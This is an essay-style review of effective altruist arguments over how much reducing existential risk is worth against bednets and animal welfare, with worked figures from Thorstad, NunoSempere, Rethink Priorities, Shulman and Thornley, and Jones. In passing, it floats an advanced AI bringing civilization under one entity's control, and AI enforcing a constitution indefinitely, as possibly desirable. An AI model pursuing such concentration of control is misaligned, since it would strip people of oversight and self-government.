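Bostrom condensed the argument into Maxipok, short for maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", one without existential catastrophe. He offered it as at best a rule of thumb, and only for people pursuing the impartial good. A rule of thumb, unlike a sacred value, has exceptions when the calculation behind it favors a different action.

A cause has what we can call dominance if it wins every comparison because its estimated value is huge, and exemption if people withhold it from comparison. Both lead to the same advice, such as to fund AI safety before bednets, so we can tell them apart by seeing how people respond when an input to the estimate changes. If the estimate falls, someone who relied on it should be willing to pay less for AI safety, and at some point should switch to bednets. Someone who has exempted the cause will keep the advice and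 look for another reason to give it.

Small changes are useless for this purpose, because halving the number of future lives in Bostrom's calculation still leaves the reduction in risk worth $200 billion in bednets. A challenge is informative only if it is big enough to threaten that lead. Several critics have made such challenges while accepting expected value and the equal importance of future people, so their opponents cannot dismiss them as holding different values.

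### Why high risk can lower the value of safety

People who prioritize existential risk often think the risk is very high. Toby Ord has put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that greater danger usually makes prevention less valuable, although one would expect the opposite.

His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

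*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect the equivalent of only four more centuries, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent. Averting a disaster now is therefore worth less if the risk stays high, because something else will probably kill everyone before long. Lowering this century's risk by an amount *f* is worth *f* × *v* / *r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the risk per century.

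We can put Bostrom's cut of one-millionth of a percentage point into this formula. With today's population, a century contains about 8 billion lives of a hundred years, so at 20 per cent risk the cut is worth

10⁻⁸ × 8,000,000,000 ÷ 0.2 = 400 lives.

Bednets could save as many lives for $1.6 million. In Bostrom's calculation, the cut in risk was worth $400 billion on the assumption that humanity, after escaping one danger, would survive the full billion years. Thorstad points out that to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep its risk of extinction below about two in a million per century.

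Even if the future keeps getting better, reducing risk is worth far less when the risk is high. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 present centuries when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5 when it is 20 per cent. In the simple model, at 20 per cent risk, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of the present century.

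The "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, would rescue the argument. It holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad explains why this matters with an example. Someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and probably a long life ahead if she survives, should spend heavily on getting through it. If she faces the same daily risk for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

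The table applies Thorstad's formulas to Bostrom's cut in risk. Except in the first row, which is Bostrom's own case, it uses today's population.

| Assumption | Lives saved by the cut | Cost of saving as many with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| One billion people survive for a billion years | 100 million | $400 billion |
| 20% risk per century for two centuries, then 0.01% | 640,000 | $2.6 billion |
| 20% risk per century for ten centuries, then 0.01% | 108,000 | $430 million |
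| 20% risk per century for two centuries, then 1% | 6,500 | $26 million |
| 20% risk in every century | 400 | $1.6 million |

So the perilous period has to be short and the later risk tiny. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting both. Humanity may grow wiser, but uniting all nations behind a common interest would raise the incentive to prevent extinction by a factor of twenty at most. Leopold Aschenbrenner's model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, but it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the feared disasters come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century.

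Thorstad leaves out the possibility that matters most for AI, which is that a sufficiently advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by bringing civilization under the control of one entity able to manage every other danger. He says only that the question is too large for his paper. People who expect AI to end the time of perils have a reason to think AI safety unusually valuable even if risk is very high today, but their case depends on a forecast about AI as well as on the size of the future.

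Thorstad also shows that assumptions about extinction risk can reverse the ranking of causes in a real cost estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. In their most favourable model, it saved a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5, far less than the roughly $100 that Thorstad derives from GiveWell's figures for the best health charities. When he added a total extinction risk of 20 per cent per century and assumed that the programme would lower risk only in this century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, which made the health charities more cost-effective. With a total risk of 1 per cent, the cost was between $13 and $50, and the programme was again cheaper than the charities.

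### How defenders replied

In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (May 2025), Mathers asked the Effective Altruism Forum whether any leading organization or longtermist had answered these arguments. Mathers noted that 80,000 Hours had committed fully to AI partly for longtermist reasons, and saw little point in soliciting serious criticism and then mostly ignoring it.

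The most popular reply came from Trammell, who knows Thorstad and thought all his important arguments had been refuted before he wrote them. Trammell's main example was asteroid tracking. If a donation to an asteroid-monitoring group does more than twice as much good in the long run as GiveWell's top charity does in the short run, then a longtermist option is the better choice for anyone deciding where to give a dollar. Others objected that hardly any longtermists donate to such groups. Karthik Tadepalli complained that people were defending work on AI with an argument that relied on quite different premises. Trammell answered that he wasn't defending work on AI or longtermism, only showing that one of Thorstad's papers failed.

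That exchange left the case for AI unchanged, but Ryan Greenblatt addressed it more directly, referring readers to earlier defences of the time of perils. Thorstad had also warned that future populations may be small, since birth rates fall as countries grow rich. Greenblatt replied that many people want to create vast numbers of digital minds, that they face no clear opposition, and that natural selection will probably raise birth rates again. A commenter on the Forum version of Thorstad's argument, *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, added that we should expect richer and smarter people to spend more on staying alive, which restores much of Bostrom's picture.

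*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues more generally that the value of preventing extinction can remain astronomical even after a large discount for uncertainty. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that humanity can ever reach near-perfect safety, and a 10 per cent chance that a world saved from one disaster would survive the others long enough to get there. Together these doubts divide the value of preventing extinction by 100.

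There is something to this. A donor who gives a 1 per cent chance to the most hopeful time of perils in the table, and otherwise expects 20 per cent risk forever, should value the cut at

0.01 × 640,000 + 0.99 × 400 ≈ 6,800 lives,

or $27 million in bednets. A slim hope of safety makes the cut 17 times as valuable as it would be without any. But the donor should also pay about a hundred times less than someone who is sure that safety lies ahead. With numbers of this size the conclusion still moves.

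*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* gives a different reason for doubt, from an effective altruist who once believed that preventing extinction was astronomically cost-effective. Avoiding extinction this decade makes the worst futures less likely, but it may mostly make slightly better ones more likely, such as those in which humanity dies out a little later. Similarly, a pen that has vanished from a desk is probably somewhere in the house, and is less likely to be millions of kilometres away. The post also compares the argument for astronomical value to supposed proofs of God, and suggests that deference to authority and a habit of considering only two outcomes help to sustain it.

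The analogy with the pen assumes what is in dispute. Preventing a particular disaster returns humanity to whatever chance of a great future it otherwise had if the disaster is just bad luck, but gains little time if it is one symptom of a civilization that keeps coming close to destroying itself. The disagreement is therefore again about whether humanity is in a time of perils that will end.

None of these people treated the question as an offence, and Forum members voted up both Mathers's challenge and Trammell's dismissal of Thorstad. Thorstad wrote his paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which is closely identified with longtermism. If the community held the cause sacred, one would expect a critic to lose standing. But Mathers complained about what organizations do with criticism, and a courteous debate is not evidence that anyone changed a budget.

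### Other ways to change the far future

The argument for putting extinction first also requires that lesser disasters do no lasting damage. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild.

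Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, test this against economists' models of population. In the Malthusian model, scarce natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, the survivors have more land each, grow richer and have more children until the population recovers. But economists broadly reject that model for modern societies, where birth rates have fallen as incomes rose. If social norms determine family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population half as large indefinitely. In the standard economic model, the Barro-Becker model, the population can shrink further, because a shortage of workers raises wages and people may then work more and have fewer children. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that disasters killing more than about 13 per cent of people would reduce the long-run population by a larger proportion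 than they killed.

They then describe a way to add people permanently without preventing any extinction. Saving a life with bednets costs about $5,000. Giving the survivor an average share of the world's capital, so that wages and birth rates stay the same, costs another $40,000. At $45,000 per person, $100 saves about 0.0022 of a life and enlarges a population of 8 billion by that fraction for good. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that 10²⁴ people will live in the future, so the gain is

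0.0022 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10⁹) = 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives per $100.

That is about a thousand times what Greaves and MacAskill estimated for money spent on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the figure literally, because it assumes that today's pattern of reproduction will hold indefinitely, and cloning or digital minds could end it. Another weakness is that their wider ranking of disasters assumes governments already divide safety spending so that an extra dollar does equal good for living people wherever it goes. If governments neglect extinction even by that standard, cheap opportunities to prevent it remain, and extinction work regains an advantage.

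The calculation is still a good way to tell whether a cause wins the comparison or is exempt from it. The 10²⁴ future lives count in favor of anything with a permanent, proportional effect on population, not only existential risk reduction. Anyone who cares about the total should want to know whether bednets with capital have such an effect. If they use the figure for AI safety but consider it absurd for bednets, they should explain why the effect of AI safety work lasts and that of bednets fades.

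MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, attack Maxipok from within longtermism. Suppose that advanced bioweapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove it, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make all of future civilization 5 per cent less valuable. If *V* is the value of the future without that government, the expected values are

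- no world government: 0.99 × *V* = 0.99*V*
- world government: 1.00 × 0.95*V* = 0.95*V*.

Maxipok recommends accepting the world government, although that is the worse choice in this case. If the bioweapons posed a 10 per cent risk, refusing the government would be worth only 0.90*V*, and accepting it would be right. Accepting becomes the better choice once the risk passes 5 per cent, so the comparison shows how much freedom is worth giving up for a better chance of survival.

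Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy, and consider three reasons to believe it. The first is that any decent civilization might gradually converge on the best way to live. They answer that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. The second is that there might be an upper limit to how good a future can be, so that most surviving civilizations would come close to it. But there seems to be no corresponding limit to how bad a future can be, which leaves a wide range of outcomes. The third is that the best use of resources might be so much better than the rest that nothing else counts. Even then, they argue, rival groups could divide up the galaxy and only some would use their share well, so the total value could fall anywhere between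 the two extremes.

They expect that some of these outcomes could become permanent this century, because an AI system could copy itself, check its goals against the original and enforce a constitution indefinitely. They want longtermists to work on any event that could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth, including decisions about the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space.

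On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that a rule of thumb like Maxipok cannot be false, and that critics should show that another rule would guide people better. The same reader defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lasting mistakes would leave the future with less than a tenth of its potential and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another pointed out that rival powers could much more easily agree not to end the world than agree on which values to make permanent. Both readers defended Maxipok on practical grounds, as a rule to keep only while it works.

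MacAskill helped to found effective altruism, so his rejection of its most absolute rule is good evidence that the rule is open to revision. But the revision is narrower than it looks, because every goal he and Assadi add is important because of the same enormous future. Their argument doesn't strengthen the case for a malaria charity. They have shown that longtermists can trade survival against the quality of what survives, but not that longtermists would trade survival for benefits to people today.

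### Fanaticism

*Contra Thorstad* also makes an argument that depends on much larger numbers. It starts from an estimate that 10⁵² happy people could exist and gives this estimate a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁴⁸ expected lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then save 10²⁸ lives in expectation. Thorstad's corrections might lower this figure by a few orders of magnitude without changing the decision. Even if 10⁵² is too high, there would still be some chance of a far larger number, or even of infinite value.

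Philosophers call this way of deciding fanaticism. A fanatical decision-maker will give up any certain good, however large, for a tiny probability of a sufficiently greater one. The term describes how someone weighs probabilities and does not imply zeal. Buying a smoke alarm also guards against an unlikely event, but the buyer can estimate the probability from records of house fires. The worry about fanaticism concerns choices determined by the size of the possible benefit when its probability is too small for anyone to estimate.

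Fanaticism makes a finite value behave like an infinite one. The probability below which a gamble stops being worthwhile is the certain benefit divided by the prize. If the certain benefit is a million lives and the future holds 10⁵², that threshold is

10⁶ ÷ 10⁵² = 10⁻⁴⁶.

To choose the million lives, a donor would have to be confident that the gamble's chance of success was below one in 10⁴⁶. An infinite value would leave no such threshold, but no study of AI or record of failed projects could justify confidence that the chance is below this one. A donor can therefore compare the options sincerely, follow the method correctly, and always get the same answer.

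At this point, dominance becomes hard to distinguish from exemption. Yet fanaticism, applied consistently, does not favour existential risk in particular. A commenter on the reply to Thorstad observed that once one action has infinite expected value, every other action does too, because each leaves some chance of the same infinite good. A participant in the thread Mathers started noted that a child saved from malaria might grow up to be an AI researcher. The choice would then depend on tiny differences between tiny probabilities, which nobody can estimate. People who count the remote possibilities that favour AI safety but ignore those that favour rival causes are exempting AI safety from comparison.

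Some philosophers would avoid this conclusion by ignoring sufficiently small probabilities or allowing a decision-maker to be averse to risk. Others put an upper limit on how valuable a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi find the limit intuitive. They judge that if we had a lasting world of a hundred billion free and very happy people, no better future would justify a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. But a limit has the odd consequence that how much good an action does today depends on how much good already exists elsewhere, so the welfare of ancient Egyptians or distant aliens could affect which charity to support. And if the universe already contains a great deal of value, people can change the total only slightly, and over such small changes a limited scale behaves much like an unlimited one.

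Many people who work on AI can justify their work without appealing to the far future. Thorstad grants that some efforts may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today, and says his arguments do little to challenge those efforts. Mathers allowed that AI safety might be one of them. An effective altruist could therefore accept every criticism above and still fund AI safety. But the maximum price they would pay should change, and perhaps their choice of projects, since work that would help only in a vast future would lose its advantage.

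### How the public ranks extinction

Few people outside the movement start from the idea that extinction is uniquely bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, asking them to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Of those who did, only 23 per cent of the Britons and 19 per cent of the Americans thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second. The rest thought more about the immediate deaths, and by that measure near-extinction is almost as bad as extinction.

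Respondents' answers depended on what the researchers told them about the future. When reminded that survivors could go on to a long future, 50 per cent in Britain and 39 per cent in the United States found extinction uniquely bad, more than before. When the researchers described that future as long and free of war, crime and sadness, the shares rose to 77 and 67 per cent. Most people told to expect such a future therefore shared the longtermist judgment that extinction is uniquely bad.

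Schubert and colleagues also questioned 71 people, recruited through effective altruist and existential risk groups, who named existential risk as their most important cause. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the usual order, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt, and 95 per cent did when told that survival would lead to a utopia. The difference was not statistically significant. This could mean that they already expected a good future, or that the future's quality made no difference to them. Describing a miserable future would have separated the two explanations, because people who value survival for what it leads to should then stop finding extinction uniquely bad, unlike people who hold survival sacred.

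Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how probable extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median American answer was 30 per cent, while the median estimate of the actual risk this century was 5 per cent. In China the figures were 40 and 15 per cent. With eight billion people alive, a 5 per cent risk amounts to 400 million expected deaths, not counting future lives.

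When one group of Americans considered extinction by itself, 63 per cent agreed that preventing it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Claims that preventing extinction comes before everything else may be as weak as Baron and Leshner found such claims to be for other protected values.

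In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold they later gave for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they gave preventing extinction no higher priority relative to health care or education than other participants did. In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by stakes and practised on examples. Afterwards they gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction, but their priorities were the same as those of people without the training.

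The public therefore fails the test of whether conclusions change when the inputs do, though it clearly does not treat preventing extinction as beyond comparison. People can keep the same ranking out of habit, or because they care more about suffering they can see, and Coleman and colleagues suspect that these priorities are hard to shift. An effective altruist who kept supporting AI safety however the numbers changed might be stubborn in the same ordinary way.

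## What effective altruists would pay to reduce existential risk

In November 2021 an effective altruist who posts as Linch asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much the movement should spend to lower existential risk by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points. Linch wanted a figure that would help funders decide which projects to support. Toby Ord had estimated the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. If a basis point is worth $100 million, removing the entire asteroid risk is worth $1 million, and a funder should leave any asteroid project that costs more to someone with other reasons to pay for it.

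The question asks people to trade human survival against money, and the replies mostly discussed how to calculate the price. Linch would gladly fund projects that reliably reduced existential risk by a basis point for $100 million, and might pay $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. Linch leaned against paying $1 billion and opposed paying much more than $10 billion. Someone asked whether the same rate held for a thousandth of a basis point at $100,000. Linch said yes, but doubted that anyone could reliably estimate an effect that small.

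Another respondent was at first willing to pay $50 million to $100 million for a one-basis-point reduction in existential risk. The respondent then considered whether it would be acceptable to take $100 million from existing longtermist organizations to get it, decided that the money would achieve more where it was, and lowered the price to between $25 million and $50 million.

The highest answers came from people who started with the value of a life. In a world of seven billion people, a basis point of existential risk represented 700,000 expected deaths. A forum user called Khorton multiplied that by $5,000, the cost of saving a life through global health, to get $3.5 billion. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) recalls answering $70 billion or more. That calculation valued each year of each person's life at $5,000, including future people, and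 discounted later years at 5 per cent a year.

### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had tried to work out how much good its last dollar would do. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, described the effort in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. If each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, the last dollar does the least good, so the funder should make every grant that does more good per dollar than that and save the rest of its money.

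In global health, GiveDirectly set the minimum return for grants, because there are so many extremely poor people that Open Philanthropy could give them its whole fortune without the returns falling much. Cotra wanted a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", a cause that could absorb a lot of money at a reasonable return. The field of AI safety was too small for this. She settled on research to speed up the response to new pathogens, which might cut the time to develop and distribute a vaccine or antiviral from many months to a month or less. Biotechnology is expensive and already employs many scientists, so a funder could be fairly sure that the money could be spent.

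Cotra's estimate for this programme was $200 trillion per world saved, or

$200 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $20 billion per basis point.

She meant it as a conservative lower bound on how much good longtermist money could do, so $20 billion was the most Open Philanthropy expected to have to pay. It thought work on AI was more cost-effective than that. The figure still puzzled Linch, because the grants Open Philanthropy was actually making seemed to imply a much lower price.

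### An eager price and a price too high

NunoSempere later tried to derive limits from first principles, in work that an organization called SoGive commissioned and that appeared on the forum only in July 2026. The lower limit starts from the thought that funders would be delighted to spend everything they have if it removed all existential risk. NunoSempere guessed that they had $3 billion to $15 billion and faced a total risk of 7 to 30 per cent. With $9 billion and 18 per cent, which is 1,800 basis points, the price is

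$9 billion ÷ 1,800 = $5 million per basis point.

The mean of the full calculation is $5.4 million. Funders should jump at any project that cheap.

To set an upper limit, NunoSempere imagined the largest effort humanity could plausibly make against something like misaligned AI. It would employ 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 100% to zero. The median cost is about $3 billion per basis point. Funders should reject anything more expensive, because it could not solve the whole problem even if everyone joined in. Cotra's pathogen programme, at $20 billion, exceeds the median but falls just within the limit's uncertainty range of $400 million to $23 billion.

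### From basis points to lives

With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point saves

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 lives

in expectation. Dividing each price by 800,000 gives a cost per present life that we can set beside the roughly $4,000 at which GiveWell's bednet grants save one.

| Source of the price | Dollars per basis point | Dollars per present life |
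|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere's lower limit | 5.4 million | 7 |
| Lowest answer above | 25 million | 31 |
| Linch, would gladly fund | 100 million | 125 |
| Linch, leaned against | 1 billion | 1,250 |
| NunoSempere's upper limit | 3 billion | 3,750 |
| Khorton | 3.5 billion | 4,375 |
| Cotra's floor | 20 billion | 25,000 |
| NunoSempere's answer in 2021 | 70 billion | 87,500 |

For a donor who cares only about people alive today and believes the estimates, reducing existential risk is as cost-effective as buying bednets at $3.2 billion per basis point. That donor should prefer a project at Linch's $100 million per basis point to bednets by a factor of about 30, but bednets to Cotra's programme by a factor of six. Spending at Open Philanthropy's floor is therefore better than spending on global health only for someone who gives considerable weight to future generations.

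The conversion leaves out those future generations, who make up nearly all the value in Bostrom's argument. It also omits existential catastrophes that leave people alive and smaller disasters that a safety project might prevent. Other omissions make existential risk work look better than it is. Bednets mostly save young children, whereas a catastrophe would kill people of all ages. If it came late in the century, many people alive today would already have died of other causes. A basis point of risk reduction may also cost much less with the first billion dollars than with later spending. One forum contributor guessed that lowering existential risk by one percentage point might cost the world $10 billion, and the next point more than $100 billion.

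A more basic difficulty is that most of these figures are prices somebody would be willing to pay, which doesn't show that any project is available at that price. A later forum post comparing causes listed existential risk work as saving lives for $125 to $1,250 each, which is Linch's range divided by 800,000. A reader pointed out that Linch had proposed a bar for funding without measuring what any project achieved. If GiveWell announced that it would fund only programmes that save a life for $500, the announcement would not create any such programmes.

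### What people mean by a price

NunoSempere suspects that people have been answering three different questions. The first is how much a saved world is worth, if each year of life is valued at the $50,000 to $100,000 or more that people in rich countries might pay for it. The second is how much a funder could spend on existential risk before global health became a better use of the money. The third is how cheaply the best available project can reduce the risk. The answers for reducing the risk by one basis point differ widely.

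| Meaning of "price" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the lives saved | 800,000 lives × 40 years × $50,000 | $1.6 trillion |
| Matching global health | 800,000 lives × $5,000 | $4 billion |
| Best available project | Cost of AI safety work ÷ risk it has removed | about $27 million |

NunoSempere uses headphones to explain the confusion. Good headphones had improved the author's mood and productivity by an amount worth at least $6,000, and the author would have paid that much had there been no alternative. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be foolish.

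A charity that can reduce existential risk by one basis point for $1 billion can claim to save lives worth 1,600 times its cost, and to be four times as good as bednets. Even if both claims are true, a donor who wants to reduce existential risk should refuse if AI safety research can achieve the same reduction for $27 million, since $1 billion would buy 37 basis points there. NunoSempere thinks that failing to compare projects with less expensive ways to reduce the same risk has inflated the apparent value of many longtermist projects.

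The $27 million figure is very uncertain. NunoSempere assumed that the AI safety community has between 300 and 10,000 members, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for an average of three to seven years. The estimate also assumes that together they have lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 per cent. If 3,000 people have worked for five years at $100,000 a year, they have cost $1.5 billion. That is $15 million per basis point if they lowered the risk by one percentage point, and $1.5 billion per basis point if they lowered it by 0.01 of a percentage point. NunoSempere's estimates range from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. SoGive suspected that the community was smaller, cost more per person and was more effective than NunoSempere assumed.

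The calculation also assumes that the community has helped. NunoSempere acknowledges that it may have done harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become, and notes that people from the closely related rationality community were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the net effect was to raise the risk, the calculation cannot give a price per basis point of risk reduced.

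The three meanings also differ as evidence about sacred values. Even someone who held human survival sacred would look for the cheapest way to reduce risk by a basis point. Linch told respondents to assume that the money came from a funder like Open Philanthropy and had in mind its longtermist spending, so a high price would mostly take money from other work on existential risk. The respondent who refused to give up $100 million for a basis point was protecting that work, not comfort or economic growth. A price of this kind is good evidence that someone compares options carefully, but weak evidence that they would trade existential risk reduction against other goods. The price that matches global health is better evidence of that, because above it the donor ought to buy bednets instead.

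### Existential risk against bednets and hens

In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities compared the cost-effectiveness of reducing existential risk, distributing malaria nets and helping farmed animals. To test whether reducing existential risk would still rank first if the far future were excluded, it counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. It assumed that population and quality of life would stay about the same over that period.

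Rethink Priorities invented twelve scenarios for a $100 million project, which vary in the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, how much risk it removes if it succeeds, and how much damage it does if it backfires. The table shows some of the results in years of healthy life per $1,000. The results for animals depend on how much welfare a hen or shrimp is capable of compared with a human, so one row uses Rethink Priorities' own estimates and another uses much lower ones.

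| Use of the money | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Existential risk, 0.2 basis points per $1 billion | 13 |
| Cleaner water for farmed shrimp, low estimate of shrimp welfare | 18.5 |
| Malaria nets | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens, low estimate of hen welfare | 73 |
| Existential risk, 0.8 basis points per $1 billion | 88 |
| Existential risk, 7.2 basis points per $1 billion | 844 |
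| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' estimate | 1,132 |
| Cleaner water for shrimp, Rethink Priorities' estimate | 1,471 |
| Existential risk, 567 basis points per $1 billion | 67,125 |

An existential risk project must remove about 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion, or one per $670 million, to do ten times as much good per dollar as bed nets. The least effective project in the table does slightly worse than nets. Under Rethink Priorities' estimates of animal welfare, projects for hens and shrimp do more good per dollar than every existential risk project it considered at all plausible. The project in the last row does far better than those for hens and shrimp, but Rethink Priorities called it implausible because even optimistic researchers do not expect to remove so much risk for so little money.

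These rankings assume that a donor cares only about expected value. Many donors also dislike wasting money or making things worse, and Rethink Priorities tested how that aversion changes the results. It compared two projects that each have a 90 per cent chance of having some effect and remove the same amount of risk if they succeed. If the first project has an effect, there is a 10 per cent chance that the effect is harmful. For the second, that chance is 45 per cent. Their expected results are 188 and 88 healthy years per $1,000, so by that measure, both are far better than nets. But for a donor even slightly averse to doing no good or doing harm, the second project is worse than spending nothing. The first keeps a positive value under a small or moderate aversion, though its advantage over nets shrinks to less than tenfold.

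How risk aversion affects the ranking depends on which risk a donor wants to avoid. Some donors dislike projects that may raise the probability of disaster, but value lowering that probability even if no disaster would have happened anyway. For them, reliable existential risk projects still do well. Others most want to avoid the worst states of the world, such as extinction. This makes existential risk work more valuable relative to the alternatives, though cage-free campaigns remain competitive with it.

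This is better evidence against exemption than a price alone, because Rethink Priorities, an organization within the movement, set up a comparison in which existential risk work could come out behind and reported that it sometimes did. However, Rethink Priorities chose the effects of the twelve projects itself, whereas for nets it could draw on trials. The comparison also leaves out the far future, which is the main reason many longtermists favour the cause, so they could accept every figure in the table without changing their minds.

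### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also set aside future generations, but they considered spending by the United States government rather than by a charitable donor. American agencies already value safety measures by the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation put at $11.8 million in 2021, with $7 million as its lowest figure. Shulman and Thornley applied this standard to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people.

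"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" uses Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to put the risk of a catastrophe from these causes at 17 per cent over a century and about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. An American's chance of dying in one within ten years is then about 1 per cent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The paper proposes measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade. Nearly all the money would go to pandemic defences such as vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring, and at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance.

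Shulman and Thornley assume that these measures lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe might spare four people in nine, each American's risk falls by about 0.055 points, which saves

0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 American lives

in expectation. At $7 million each, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. Americans alive today would receive about $517 billion of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley think that a cut of 0.5 points is more likely, which makes the benefits over five times the cost, and with the department's main value for a life and a lower discount rate the ratio passes 20.

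This government would pay up to $40 billion per basis point, double Cotra's figure. The measures would save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is cheap by the standards of American road safety but expensive by GiveWell's, because a government compares the cost with what its citizens would pay for their own safety, while GiveWell looks anywhere in the world for where it can save lives most cheaply.

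The weak point is the assumption that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. In the conservative version of the calculation, the programme stops paying for itself if the reduction is below about 0.062 points, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell 0.06 from 0.1 by imagining worlds. Their preferred assumptions leave much more room for error. They also point out that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if all they did was make outbreaks like COVID-19 somewhat rarer, and that effect is much easier to assess.

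Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to accept this finite price in politics. A government that saw the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would never agree to that. They want longtermists to commit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and to persuade people to pay voluntarily for extras such as refuges from which civilization could recover. This limits what longtermists may demand, but part of their argument is that the policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strictly longtermist one. Someone who privately put no finite price on survival could therefore accept the limit as the best deal available.

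### Jones on the share of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to AI alone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those exposed to the threat. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. If policymakers value a life at $10 million, then avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth

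0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person,

which is more than a year's GDP per head, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, this comes to roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year. It is the value of removing the whole risk, however, and what a country should spend depends on how much of the risk its money can remove.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, modelled how much to spend on reducing AI risk. In the baseline case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade, half of that risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. When Jones varied the assumptions one at a time, the optimal share ranged from 5.9 per cent, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5 per cent, if people also care about one future generation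 as large as the present one. He then ran ten million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, all ignoring future generations. The optimal share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

The high percentages are hard to reconcile with the $10 million per life that Jones assumes. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, but the resulting 0.33-percentage-point reduction in existential risk is worth only $33,000. The model appears to include the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If this were corrected, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety, so the optimal spending would be zero.

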